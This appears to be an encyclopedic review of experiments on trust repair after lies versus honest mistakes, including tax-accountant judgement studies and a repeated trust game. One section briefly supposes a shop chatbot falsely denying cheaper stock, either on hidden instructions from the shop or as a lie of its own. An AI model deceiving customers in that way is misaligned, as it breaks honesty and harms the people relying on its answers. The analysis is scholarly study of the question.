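# Trust repair after discovered deception in human and human-AI studies

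## What counts as trust, a lie and a repair

Trust repair is the attempt to raise someone's trust again after a breach, either through words, such as an apology or a promise, or through a run of good conduct. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies when they wrote *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Researchers have since run many more experiments, including some in which a robot or chatbot breaks the trust. Much of this work bears on the common-sense idea that people find a lie harder to forgive than a mistake.

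That combines several claims. Suppose a builder has not plastered a kitchen by Friday, and the customer loses a week. The loss is the same in each of three cases. The builder may have promised Friday in good faith and misjudged how long the first coat would take to dry. He may have promised Friday although he had already agreed to spend the week on a better-paid job across town. Or he may have named no day and left for the better-paid job when the offer came.

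Someone who calls the lie worse might mean that the customer's trust drops further, that the builder will need more punctual jobs to win it back, that she will never again give him a key however punctual he is, or that she now doubts builders in general. They might also be comparing the lie with either the misjudged plaster or the open desertion. A study can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

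### Trust and its grounds

In *Not so different after all*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) looked for what different disciplines' accounts of trust have in common. They defined trust as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because she has positive expectations of someone else's intentions or behaviour, and later experimenters adopted this definition. Kim and colleagues treat the expectation and the intention separately. A customer's opinion that a builder is skilled and honest is a trusting belief, and her readiness to give him a key is a trusting intention.

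The vulnerability matters because people easily confuse trusting someone with being able to predict them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His employees can predict what he will do, but that doesn't make them trust him with bad news.

Mayer and colleagues also asked what makes one party seem worth trusting, and reduced a long list of proposals to three grounds:

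- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. A fine plasterer may be hopeless at wiring.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusting person believes that the other wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is her perception that the other keeps to principles she finds acceptable.

A person can meet some of the grounds for trust without meeting them all. A builder may be skilled and scrupulous but have no particular attachment to a customer, so she hesitates to tell him how much money she has. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, because people can learn about it from others' reports, whereas evidence of benevolence takes time to build up. This affects how far the experiments generalise, because Kim and colleagues deliberately studied people with little or no shared history, for whom, on this model,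 a mark against someone's integrity should count most.

### Lies, deception and two kinds of violation

Deception is an intentional attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false. A lie is deception by a false statement. Philosophers disagree about exactly what both words cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional view, in which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes the statement to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Strictly, the statement doesn't have to be false, as long as the speaker believes it is.

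An honest error therefore falls outside the definition. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. She has misled him, but many philosophers would not say she has deceived him. Some deception involves no lie. If the builder truthfully tells the customer that his van has been in the garage all week, but leaves out that he borrowed another van to get to the better-paid job, he has deceived her with a true statement. This is usually called paltering.

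The traditional definition of deceiving adds that the trick has to work. For research on trust that condition can go, since a customer who sees through the builder's story at once has as much reason to distrust him as one who believed it for a month. What does matter is exposure. An exposed lie is one that the person deceived, or the public, has learned was a lie, and until that moment a successful lie may well raise trust. (Proof is not necessary for damage. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, an unproven accusation was enough to lower trust.)

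Researchers often sort breaches by which ground for trust they damage. People attribute a competence violation to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation to dishonesty or a lack of principle. The misjudged plaster is a competence violation, and the false promise is an integrity violation. Many customers would also see an integrity violation in the builder who promised nothing and left for more money, although he told no lie. Mayer and colleagues include a sense of justice, consistency and acceptable principles under integrity, along with the match between a person's words and deeds. A builder who underpays his apprentice therefore fails on integrity even if he says nothing false to anyone.

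So an experiment that compares integrity violations with competence violations is evidence about lying only if the integrity violation was a lie. Kim and colleagues used an awkward case, in which participants judged a job applicant whom former colleagues accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either from ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. The encyclopedia counts an untruthful statement on a tax return as a lie, but the applicant's lie was to the tax office, not to the participants who rated her trustworthiness.

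The two types of violation also overlap. In the pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant before and after the accusation. Whether she was accused of ignorance or dishonesty, their ratings of both her competence and her integrity fell. Kim and colleagues suspected that this was partly an artefact, because they had stopped the video straight after the accusation and left the students wondering what else would come out. Even so, the type of a violation depends on how the injured person interprets it, and she may see it as a failure of both competence and integrity.

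### Four things a study can measure

Whether a repair has worked depends on what the researcher measures. The first fall is the drop in trust from just before the violation to just after it. The speed of recovery is how much of the lost trust each later good act restores. The recovery ceiling is the level at which trust settles, however long the good conduct continues. Spillover is distrust that extends from the offender to others of its kind.

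Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) complained in *Models of Interpersonal Trust* that most empirical research on trust measures it at a single point in time. A single measurement after a violation can show that trust is low, but not whether it is rising.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, followed trust over several rounds of a money game and fitted a curve in which speed and ceiling are separate numbers. A simplified version of such a curve is:

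*T*(*n*) = *C* − (*C* − *L*) × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Here *L* is the level of trust just after the violation, *C* is the ceiling, *n* is the number of good acts since, and *s* is the share of the remaining gap that each good act closes.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Two customers each rate the builder at 80 out of 100 before the missed Friday and at 30 after it. One has a ceiling of 80 and the other a ceiling of 50. Each punctual job closes half the gap between a customer's current trust and her ceiling. The last row of the table adds a third customer, who has a ceiling of 80 but closes only a tenth of the gap each time.

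| Punctual jobs since the breach | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 80, closes half the gap | 30 | 55 | 68 | 77 | 80 |
| Ceiling 50, closes half the gap | 30 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Ceiling 80, closes a tenth of the gap | 30 | 35 | 40 | 47 | 74 |

All three customers lost fifty points, so a researcher who measured only the fall would report that they reacted alike. A researcher who stopped after four jobs would misjudge which customer was less forgiving, because the one whose trust will never pass 50 is then at 49, while the one who will eventually forgive almost everything is at 47. A claim about a ceiling therefore needs either a long run of observations or a fitted curve extended beyond the data, as Schweitzer and colleagues had to use.

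Such a curve does not show spillover. Mayer and colleagues restricted their model to one trusting party and one trusted party, but to detect spillover a researcher has to ask about trust in someone else, such as the next builder, who has done nothing wrong.

### Worse than a mistake, or worse than open selfishness

The everyday claim compares the builder who made a promise knowing that he would be elsewhere with the builder who misjudged his plaster. The first builder not only lied but also deliberately put his own profit first. If the customer forgives the second builder sooner, she may be reacting to the first builder's greed rather than to his lie.

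To isolate the effect of a lie, a researcher has to keep the selfish act the same and vary only what the partner says. In a game run by Schweitzer and colleagues, every participant met a partner who kept all the money for the first two rounds, and half of them had first received messages falsely promising a share. According to the fitted curve, trust settled at a lower level among those who had been lied to. The other half received no message in those rounds, so "openly selfish" describes their partner only loosely. Trust might have settled at a different level if the partner had announced that he meant to keep everything.

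Nobody in that game lost money through a partner's honest mistake, so the result cannot show that lies are harder to forgive than mistakes. It is easy to cite it that way, because the abstract states that trust harmed by untrustworthy acts and deception "never fully recovers", and a hurried reader will assume the comparison is with honest mistakes. To conclude that lies are harder to forgive than mistakes, we would also have to assume that trust recovers at least as well after an honest mistake as after a partner openly takes the money. That is plausible in most settings, but it is an empirical claim that might fail where a mistake does serious harm and suggests that more will follow; a patient, for example, could reasonably prefer a greedy surgeon to one who makes surgical errors.

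### Stated trust and reliance

Researchers can measure trust by asking people how much they trust someone or by watching what they do. Lewicki and colleagues describe a behavioural tradition, which treats trust as a choice such as cooperating in a game, and a psychological tradition, which studies expectations, intentions and feelings. Stated trust is the trust a person reports, while reliance is acting on what a person or system says, regardless of stated trust.

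Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, and they noted that people often cooperate without trust. An employee may work with a colleague she distrusts because she knows their manager would punish the colleague for any trick. The kitchen customer may let the builder come back because no one else is free before Christmas. People can also act with less trust than they profess, as when someone says that all is forgiven and then checks every invoice.

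In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, the two measures of trust, participants' ratings and their decisions to hand over money, agreed closely. Only 24 of 262 participants ever gave their partner a higher trust rating in a round where they kept their money than in one where they handed it over. But the setting favoured agreement, because participants had one decision to make, could refuse with little consequence, and rated their trust immediately after choosing. An office worker whose employer provides a single chatbot has far less room to act on her distrust, so her continued use of it is weak evidence that she has forgiven it for a deception.

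### False statements by AI systems

Mayer and colleagues use the word "trust" only when the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition. By their definition, a person who sees a chatbot this way can trust it, even if it has no volition. It is harder to say whether the chatbot can lie to her.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that no cheaper model is in stock when one is. This may be an error caused by an out-of-date stock list. It may be an instructed falsehood, where the shop gave the chatbot instructions, which the customer never sees, to deny that cheaper models exist. In that case the shop is the liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one person can lie to another through an intermediary that is not a person, as when someone types false answers into a bank's cash machine, and a chatbot can also be that kind of intermediary. The denial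 may also be a lie by the system itself, if the system had the correct information and produced the denial to make the customer believe it, without being instructed to. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have the kind of beliefs and intentions this requires.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions well. The encyclopedia discusses Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe but has no opinion himself about whether it is. Under one proposed definition, he deceives her because he deliberately gives her a false belief that he does not hold. A chatbot that produces a confident answer with no belief behind it looks more like Michael than like Steffi, who believed what she said about the Friday talk. How closely it resembles Michael depends, again, on whether anything in the chatbot amounts to an intention.

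The customer sees the same sentence on her screen in all of these cases. To tell them apart, she would need the stock list, the shop's instructions and the system's logs, and she usually has access to none of them. She could at least check the builder's story by driving across town to look for his van, but here she has to guess or accept someone else's explanation, and that determines whether she sees the breach as a competence violation or an integrity violation. In an experiment, the researcher can supply the explanation by telling participants that the machine lied. Outside the laboratory, it often comes from the firm that runs the system, which has an interest in calling the falsehood a fault rather than a lie.

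## Judgement experiments comparing dishonesty with incompetence

In a judgement experiment, participants read or watch an account of a breach of trust and then rate the person responsible. This method suits comparisons of dishonesty with incompetence because researchers can keep the breach the same and change only the reason for it, so the breach itself can't explain any difference in trust.

### What one act reveals about character

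Most of these experiments rest on a 1979 model by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer of how people judge character from behaviour. As Kim and colleagues explain, people assume that an honest person will not cheat whatever the circumstances, while a dishonest person cheats when there is something to gain and behaves well when there isn't, or when someone is watching. People therefore treat one act of cheating as strong evidence of dishonesty but learn little from one honest act, because either kind of person could have done it.

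People make the opposite assumptions about skill. They assume that a skilled person can do badly when she lacks the motivation or opportunity to do well, but that an unskilled person can't perform above her level. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. Kim and colleagues give the example that people consider someone a home-run hitter after a single home run, even if he strikes out afterwards, and consider someone an embezzler after a single embezzlement, even if she never steals again.

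Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose an employer thinks that 80 per cent of accountants are honest, that an honest one falsifies one return in a hundred, and that a dishonest one falsifies one in five. She also thinks that 80 per cent are skilled, that a skilled accountant gets a hard return wrong three times in ten, and that an unskilled one gets it wrong nineteen times in twenty. Bayes' rule gives her new opinion after each return:

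odds after = odds before × (chance of this return from a good accountant ÷ chance of it from a bad one)

| The employer's confidence that the accountant is | At the start | After one bad return | After one good return following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 80% | 17% | 20% |
| skilled | 80% | 56% | 95% |

Trust in the accountant who made an error rises above its starting level after one success. The accountant who cheated needs about fourteen honest returns in a row to regain trust, and perhaps more, because a dishonest accountant who knows her employer is checking will also file honest returns.

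With a small change in the assumed probabilities, the model predicts a permanent loss of trust instead of a slow recovery. If the employer believes that honest accountants never falsify anything, one falsified return reduces her confidence to zero, and no number of good returns can raise it. Kim and colleagues state the assumption in this absolute form, so the model, taken literally, predicts no recovery. If the assumption allows rare exceptions, the model predicts that recovery is slow but possible.

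### The job applicant's tax return

Kim and colleagues tested the model's prediction about how people should respond to an accusation. An apology admits the act and promises to do better. If the act was an error, the admission should do little harm to trust and the promise should help a lot. Admitting a deliberate fraud should badly damage trust, and the promise should do almost nothing to repair it, so the accused may do better to deny everything.

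In the first experiment, 200 students, most of them on graduate business courses, played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview with actors and followed it in a transcript. The recruiter, whose only evidence was hearsay, told the applicant that former colleagues had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return, either from ignorance or on purpose. The applicant either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The students then rated their trust in her on scales from 1 to 7, with 7 being the most trust.

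| Accusation and answer | Her integrity | Her competence | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.22 |
| Intent, apology | 2.73 | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Intent, denial | 4.39 | 5.62 | 4.45 |

An apology worked better than a denial when the applicant was accused of ignorance, but worse when she was accused of acting intentionally. This interaction was statistically reliable for perceived integrity, for hiring and for how much responsibility the students would give her, but not for perceived competence or for a general measure of willingness to take risks with her. The interaction for hiring disappeared once the analysis controlled for perceived integrity, which suggests that her answer affected her chances of being hired by changing how honest she seemed.

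Apologising raised the applicant's hiring rating by only a third of a point when she was accused of ignorance, but lowered it by almost a whole point when she was accused of acting intentionally. The second result can be explained without a theory of character, because students who heard her deny fraud were rating someone who might be innocent, while those who heard her apologise were rating someone who had confessed.

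### When the truth comes out

The second experiment removed the doubt about whether the applicant was guilty. After the film, another 444 students read a memo from the company's personnel department with an attached ruling from the state accountancy board on official-looking letterhead. The board had audited the applicant's files and found her either guilty or innocent.

| Charge and rating | Guilty, had apologised | Guilty, had denied | Innocent, had apologised | Innocent, had denied |
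|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: her integrity | 4.60 | 2.62 | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Intent: her integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 | 3.39 | 5.30 |
| Ignorance: willingness to hire | 4.21 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Intent: willingness to hire | 4.07 | 2.82 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that denial remained the better response to an accusation of intentional wrongdoing even after the facts were known. That holds only when guilty and innocent applicants are averaged together. Among guilty applicants, denial scored higher on only two of five measures, by 0.09 and 0.15 points, and it scored 1.25 points lower on hiring. Its overall advantage came from the innocent applicants, whose denials were true.

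The second column is the most relevant to lying. The deliberate fraud harmed the tax office, but a guilty applicant who denies the charge has lied to the people deciding whether to trust her. For the applicant whose original fault was ignorance, a false denial turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. It lowered her perceived integrity by two points, to the level of the applicant who had cheated on purpose, and lowered her hiring score by 1.36 points.

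The same lie made almost no difference to the deliberate cheat's perceived integrity, presumably because that rating had little further to fall. Kim and colleagues found this troubling and warned that people with something to hide have too little to lose by denying it. Most of their measures support this warning, but the most consequential one, willingness to hire, does not, because managers were 1.25 points less willing to hire someone who had lied.

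These comparisons are between a lie and an apology, which includes regret and a promise as well as the truth. No guilty applicant in this experiment stayed silent, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of apologising rather than the harm done by lying. The board's ruling also used the word "malfeasance", which usually implies deliberate wrongdoing, so some students may have doubted that the ignorant applicant had really been ignorant.

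Kim and colleagues compared the first experiment with their pilot study and judged that neither apology nor denial had repaired trust completely. That judgement is fair for the ratings that the accusations lowered most. In the pilot, the applicant's competence rating fell from 5.64 to 2.68 after she was accused of ignorance, and the most effective response raised it to 4.56. Her integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 after she was accused of acting intentionally, and denial raised it to 4.39. Some other ratings recovered fully. When the applicant apologised for her ignorance, her integrity rating was 5.32, the same as before the accusation.

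In the second experiment, when the applicant denied fraud and the board then cleared her, she finished above the pilot group's starting level on all five measures. When the board found her guilty, willingness to hire her stayed well below that level, whatever she had said. The comparison is rough because the pilot group were all undergraduates, while the main groups included graduate students.

### Silence, excuses and compensation

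*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) used the same job interview, with 102 graduate business students as judges, but added a response in which the applicant neither confirmed nor denied the accusation. She said that the matter was complex and should stay confidential between her and her old firm. When she was accused of acting intentionally, students rated her integrity at 2.22 if she apologised, 3.57 if she declined to comment and 4.41 if she denied the charge. When she was accused of acting out of ignorance, the ratings were 4.98, 4.17 and 4.21 respectively.

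Declining to comment was never the best answer. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others, who found that people tend to believe a claim as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have time and motivation. People therefore keep believing an accusation that nobody contradicts. If so, silence should do as badly as the worse of the other two answers. It did for hiring, but for perceived integrity it did reliably better than the worse answer, so the results only partly supported the theory.

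An apology can also place some of the blame on circumstances. Kim and three colleagues compared such apologies with ones that accept all the blame in 2006. According to Gao and Yan's *Verbal or Written?* (2022), they found that blaming circumstances repairs trust better after an integrity violation, while accepting all the blame works better after a competence violation. The reasoning is the same as for denial. Someone who says her boss pressed her into the fraud admits the act but disputes what it reveals about her.

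Gao and Yan compared spoken with written apologies, again using the story of the tax accountant. They reported that written apologies worked better after integrity violations and spoken ones after competence violations. In the first of their three experiments, 499 students in eastern China only read about the apology, whether it was spoken or written, so the result does not show the effect of hearing a voice or seeing a face.

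The manner of a denial matters too. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 American undergraduates imagined that they worked in a company's accounting department and that their boss had committed an integrity violation. As a result, either they had missed a promotion they deserved or the whole department had lost its bonus. When they confronted the boss, he either apologised or denied the violation, with or without showing that he understood their anger. Showing this understanding raised trust in general, and when combined with a denial it markedly raised the boss's perceived integrity. One advantage over the tax-return studies is that participants had to imagine being the injured party. But the rise in trust is hardly reassuring, because a liar can easily express sympathy.

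Compensation ought to be more informative than words because it costs the offender something, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the words that come with it. In a 1995 experiment by Bradford and Garrett, a company whose drug had made people ill did better with an apology than with a denial, but the apology included a pledge to pay the patients' medical bills. Participants may have responded to the money, the regret or both. The case was also a safety failure rather than a deception. It's not obvious that money would help as much after a lie, because it can cover a client's loss without showing whether the offender's next statement will be true.

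### Groups as judges and companies as offenders

People outside the laboratory seldom judge an offender entirely alone. In *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) showed the tax-accountant interview to 673 students. Each student rated the applicant once alone and once in a group of three to six; some did the individual rating first and others the group rating. The analysis included only the 142 groups that had understood both the charge and the answer.

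Among first-time raters, willingness to hire her was 4.78 for individuals and 4.13 for groups. The groups were harsher mainly when she had given the less effective answer, such as an apology for fraud. The researchers had also expected groups to be more generous than individuals when she gave the more effective answer, but they found no reliable difference. The arguments that members heard for and against her helped explain the groups' verdicts, but the pressure they felt to agree did not.

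The discussion still affected students' ratings when they were free to disagree with the group. Students who rated her alone after a five-minute group discussion put their willingness to hire her at 4.19, against 4.75 for students who had not yet discussed her. An offender whose colleagues talk about what she did may therefore face more distrust than experiments in which people judge alone suggest. In a side study with 118 students, Kim and colleagues found the same crossing pattern when the denial left out the complaint about office politics, so the complaint did not explain the earlier result.

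Companies have more to gain from a denial than most job applicants do, and often more control over the evidence. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), 282 students at a Swedish university read newspaper articles about an invented energy company whose executives were suspected of paying bribes abroad. In the weak-evidence version, official investigations were still under way and the supposed recipients denied everything. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking a bribe from an executive. The company either admitted the bribes and apologised or called the allegations groundless.

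When the evidence was weak, the company's perceived integrity was 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers expected the stronger evidence, a film, to reverse this, but denial still led by 3.16 to 2.43. On the students' willingness to trust the company, denial's lead shrank from 0.72 of a point with the weak evidence to a statistically unreliable 0.15 with the film. These results give weaker support for lying than the paper's title suggests. The students who saw the strong evidence rated its strength at only 4.84 out of 7, and Fuoli and colleagues accept that a denial may have kept some credibility. They also suggest that Swedish students may find corruption in a Swedish company hard to believe.

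The result is less paradoxical when considered alongside the accountancy board's ruling. Denial helps in proportion to the chance that it is true. That chance is considerable when the accusation is hearsay, and a grainy film lowers it without eliminating it. Once an official finding rules out that chance, denial loses nearly all its advantage in ratings of character and seriously hurts the person's prospects of being hired. Anyone who follows the advice to deny integrity violations is therefore gambling on never being found out.

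Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, help explain why the studies of companies disagree. In an experiment with 368 participants, they compared an apology with an excuse and with a refusal to accept the charge. People found the apology more credible than the other responses, which raised trust, but it also made the company seem more responsible, which lowered trust. Which effect is stronger should depend on what the public already knows. If everyone has seen proof that the company paid the bribes, an admission adds little blame, so its main effect should be to raise trust through its credibility.

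### How much worse is dishonesty?

Most of these experiments test which response repairs trust best, not whether people trust a dishonest person less than an incompetent one. The published averages allow a rough comparison of the two. It should include only the participants who heard an apology, since a denial leaves them unsure whether there was a breach. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment by Ferrin and colleagues, about a chief executive.

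| Breach admitted with an apology | Willingness to take a risk: ignorance | Willingness to take a risk: intent | Willingness to hire: ignorance | Willingness to hire: intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, tax return, no ruling | 3.30 | 3.33 | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| Kim and colleagues, tax return, ruled guilty | 3.19 | 2.90 | 4.21 | 4.07 |
| Ferrin and colleagues, tax return | 3.57 | 2.96 | 4.47 | 3.06 |
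| Ferrin and colleagues, chief executive | 3.70 | 2.39 | not asked | not asked |

In every experiment, participants thought the deliberate offender much less honest than the incompetent one, by between two and almost three points, but how they would treat the two varied widely. The gap in willingness to hire ranged from 0.14 to 1.41 points, and one experiment found no gap in willingness to take a risk. In both experiments by Kim and colleagues, students would have given the deliberate offender slightly more responsibility once she had the job.

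This makes sense if trust depends on what someone is being trusted to do. An accountant who doesn't know the tax code can't handle a client's accounts unsupervised, however honest she is. The accountant who cheated knows the code, and cheated in a client's favour. A manager might reasonably worry more about the first than the second, so the broad claim that integrity violations do more harm than competence violations is too simple for this case. *Denial and Empathy* cites a 2010 study by Tsai and colleagues in support of that claim. Three of the four rows also share one story and one circle of researchers, so they are poor evidence of how well the difference holds in other settings.

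The chief executive experiment comes closest to the comparison people usually have in mind when they talk about lying. Ferrin and colleagues showed 241 business students in Singapore two television news reports, filmed in a real news studio, about a technology company in trouble. The chief executive asked his employees to accept an average pay cut of 10 per cent and promised to give up company shares worth about a tenth of his own pay. The employees agreed, and their representatives said his promise had been pivotal. A newspaper article then reported that he had received the shares after all, because his contract made it impossible to cancel them. In one version, anonymous sources said he had known this when he made the promise, while in the other he had not known.

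The executive's words and the employees' loss were the same in both versions, and only his knowledge differed, so the comparison is between a lie and an honest mistake. When he apologised, students who thought he had lied were 1.31 points less willing to take a risk with him than students who thought he had made a mistake, a gap of well over one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). The gap was 0.60 when he denied having received the shares and 0.21 when he declined to comment. The last gap is small mainly because declining to comment made students much less willing to take a risk with even the honest executive.

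This is the strongest evidence here that people trust a liar less than someone who made the same false statement in good faith, but it has weaknesses. Students read in one version of the article that such an error would show a lack of integrity, and in the other that it would show a lack of competence, so they didn't have to reach that judgement themselves. The lie had also made the executive richer at his employees' expense, so the experiment can't separate dislike of the lie from dislike of the greed. Finally, the students were spectators who hadn't taken a pay cut or been harmed by believing a promise.

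Participants gave all of these ratings soon after the accused person answered, before that person had done anything else. The ratings measure the first fall in trust and the immediate effect of what the person said. Participants saw no later honest behaviour, whereas the employer in the invented example needed about fourteen honest returns before she trusted her accountant again.

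## Repeated money games in which a player is caught lying

A repeated money game continues past the point where a judgement experiment stops. The cheated player must decide several times whether to risk money on the same partner, which gives the researcher repeated measurements of trust. The usual version is the trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Schweitzer and colleagues used this game to study how trust is affected when the recipient lies as well as keeping the money.

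### Seven rounds with a scripted partner

Each participant started every round with $6, which she could keep or pass to a partner in another room. She could also keep $3 and give him $3, but few did. If she passed all $6, it became $18, and the partner could return $18, $12, $9, $6 or nothing. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid her what she had earned in it.

The partner was fictitious and followed the same script for every participant, returning nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in each of the next five. Participants knew only that there would be at least seven rounds and that the last one would be announced. In each round, both players supposedly wrote down their choices before learning the other's, so a participant who kept her $6 still found out what he would have returned. Otherwise, participants who stopped passing money after round 2 would never have learned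 that he had started returning it, and the researchers could not have distinguished lasting distrust from ignorance of the change.

The groups differed only in the messages they received. Before round 1, half the participants received a handwritten note in which the partner said he would return $12 if they passed. Before round 2, he wrote to them that this time he really would. The other half received a sheet with a ticked box showing that he had chosen not to write. Before round 3, participants received either no message, a promise to return $9 in every round including the last, an apology, or both the promise and the apology. The 262 students were split into eight groups of 30 to 39.

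### The shape of the recovery

Schweitzer and colleagues modelled each participant's chance of passing her money. For rounds 3 to 6 their curve is:

log odds of passing = *α* + *A* − *B* × exp(−*δ*(*r* − 3))

Like the simplified recovery curve above, this one has a ceiling, *A*, and a speed, *δ*. *B* is the distance between the ceiling and the level of trust in round 3, *r* is the round, and *α* is the participant's general readiness to trust people. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of passing and the chance of not passing. A value of 0 means an even chance, 3 means about 95 per cent and −3 about 5 per cent. The curve uses log odds because one drawn directly in percentages could climb past 100.

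For participants who received no message before round 3 and whose partner had not lied, the estimates are *A* = 4.37, *B* = 7.40 and *δ* = 0.745. A participant with an average readiness to trust therefore begins round 3 at 4.37 − 7.40 = −3.03, a 5 per cent chance of passing, and each fair return closes about half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, *A*. If the partner had lied, the estimates are *A* = 0.35, *B* = 3.16 and *δ* = 2.81. The participant then begins at nearly the same place, −2.81, and a single fair return closes 94 per cent of the distance, but she has less than half as far to go because her ceiling is much lower.

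| Chance of passing | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant, no lies | 5% | 70% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Typical participant, two lies | 6% | 54% | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| Published gap, averaged over all participants | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.37 |

With or without the lies, participants were equally unwilling to pass in round 3, when trust was at its lowest. Trust fell further among deceived participants, but only because the lies had made them 35 percentage points more likely to pass in round 2. The groups differed during the recovery, though the difference was statistically doubtful in round 4 and became clear only from round 5.

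The estimated speed of recovery, as defined by the curve, was higher after deception, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference may be due to chance. Deceived participants responded to the first fair return but largely stopped responding to later ones.

Schweitzer and colleagues had expected lasting harm because a lie shows that the theft was intentional, a version of the argument that dishonesty reveals more about character than failure does. By that reasoning, deceived participants should already have been warier in round 3. They may have been, but hardly anyone in either group was passing by then, so greater wariness could hardly have reduced passing further.

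Financial losses are another possible explanation for the gap. Judging from the partner's average takings, deceived participants passed their money 72 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, against 46 per cent for those who had received no message. The lies therefore led more people to lose money, and losing $6 may have a lasting effect on trust that reading a false message does not. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control who experienced a loss. Participants who passed early regained trust faster, which seems to count against this explanation, but they were probably more trusting to begin with.

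### Promises and apologies after a lie

A promise from a partner who had taken the money without lying raised the chance of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points. This advantage then shrank to 35 points, then 15, then 7, and eventually disappeared, because participants who had received no promise could see that he was now returning $9.

When the partner had lied, the same promise raised the chance that a participant would pass in round 3 by only about 7 points. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a lie makes the liar's later statements less credible. The partner had already given his word twice, and a participant who ignored his third assurance lost little by waiting a round to see what he did.

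The apology had no reliable effect on recovery, with or without earlier lies. In it, the player said he had "screwed up" and was sorry for trying to take so much. He did not mention the false notes, explain himself or offer any money back. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that an apology for the deception itself might have worked better, and note that the successful apology in Kim and colleagues' tax-return study came with a promise. The apology-only groups took part at a different time from the others, so comparisons with them are slightly less reliable.

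According to the abstract, the harm lasts "even when deceived participants receive a promise, an apology" and a run of fair treatment. The projected figures support that phrase less than one would expect. The share of participants who would pass is the partner's projected long-run earnings divided by the $9 he keeps each time. The trust ratings in the table come from a questionnaire after the final round, where 7 means the most trust.

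| Message before round 3 | Long-run passing, no lies | Long-run passing, two lies | Final rating, no lies | Final rating, two lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

The lies reduced long-run passing by 37 points when there was no message, but by only about a dozen when there was both a promise and an apology. The estimates are very uncertain, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The published test of lasting harm compares only the groups that received no message before round 3, and the figures for the groups that received both a promise and an apology are too imprecise to show whether the harm lasted for them too.

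The ratings suggest the opposite. Participants who had received two lies, a promise and an apology still rated the partner more than two points lower than those who had received only the promise and apology. But the rating combines trust with integrity, honesty and reliability, and a participant could reasonably consider a partner dishonest and still pass them money after seeing them return half of it several times. Stated trust and reliance may have differed here, although they agreed closely when participants rated their trust each round.

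### What the lie earned and cost

The partner's takings show whether lying paid. Averaged over the four messages he might send before round 3, they were:

| Partner's earnings per round | Two lies | No lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | $12.10 | $8.53 | +$3.57 |
| Rounds 3 to 6 | $3.95 | $6.48 | −$2.53 |
| Long run (projected) | $5.49 | $8.01 | −$2.52 |

The lies earned the partner an extra $3.57 in each of the first two rounds, or $7.14 in total. He then loses $2.53 in each round he behaves well, so the gain is gone within three such rounds. After that, he loses about $2.50 a round compared with a partner who had simply taken the money.

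Schweitzer and colleagues describe these averages as the results with no other communication, but their breakdown shows that the averages cover all four messages. A partner who sends no message before round 3 gains more from the lies at the start ($9.24) and loses less in rounds 3 to 6 ($1.89 a round) than the averages suggest, so he doesn't fall behind until the fifth round of good conduct. The difference arises because a partner who never lied can restore trust at once with a promise and a liar can't, which accounts for much of the early cost of lying.

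In either version, lying is profitable if the relationship is short enough. A seller who will never meet the customer again has no reason to care about the projected loss. In the game, each participant also learns at the end of the round that the note was false, whereas outside the laboratory a liar may collect the early gain for years before being caught.

The deceived participant's caution also loses her money. Once the partner has reformed, she earns $6 each time she refuses to pass, instead of the $9 she would have earned by passing. With no later messages, the two players' projected joint earnings are $12.28 a round after lies and $16.72 without them, out of a possible $18. Her refusals are still reasonable, since she can't know that the script will never again have him keep the money.

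### Liars who chose to lie

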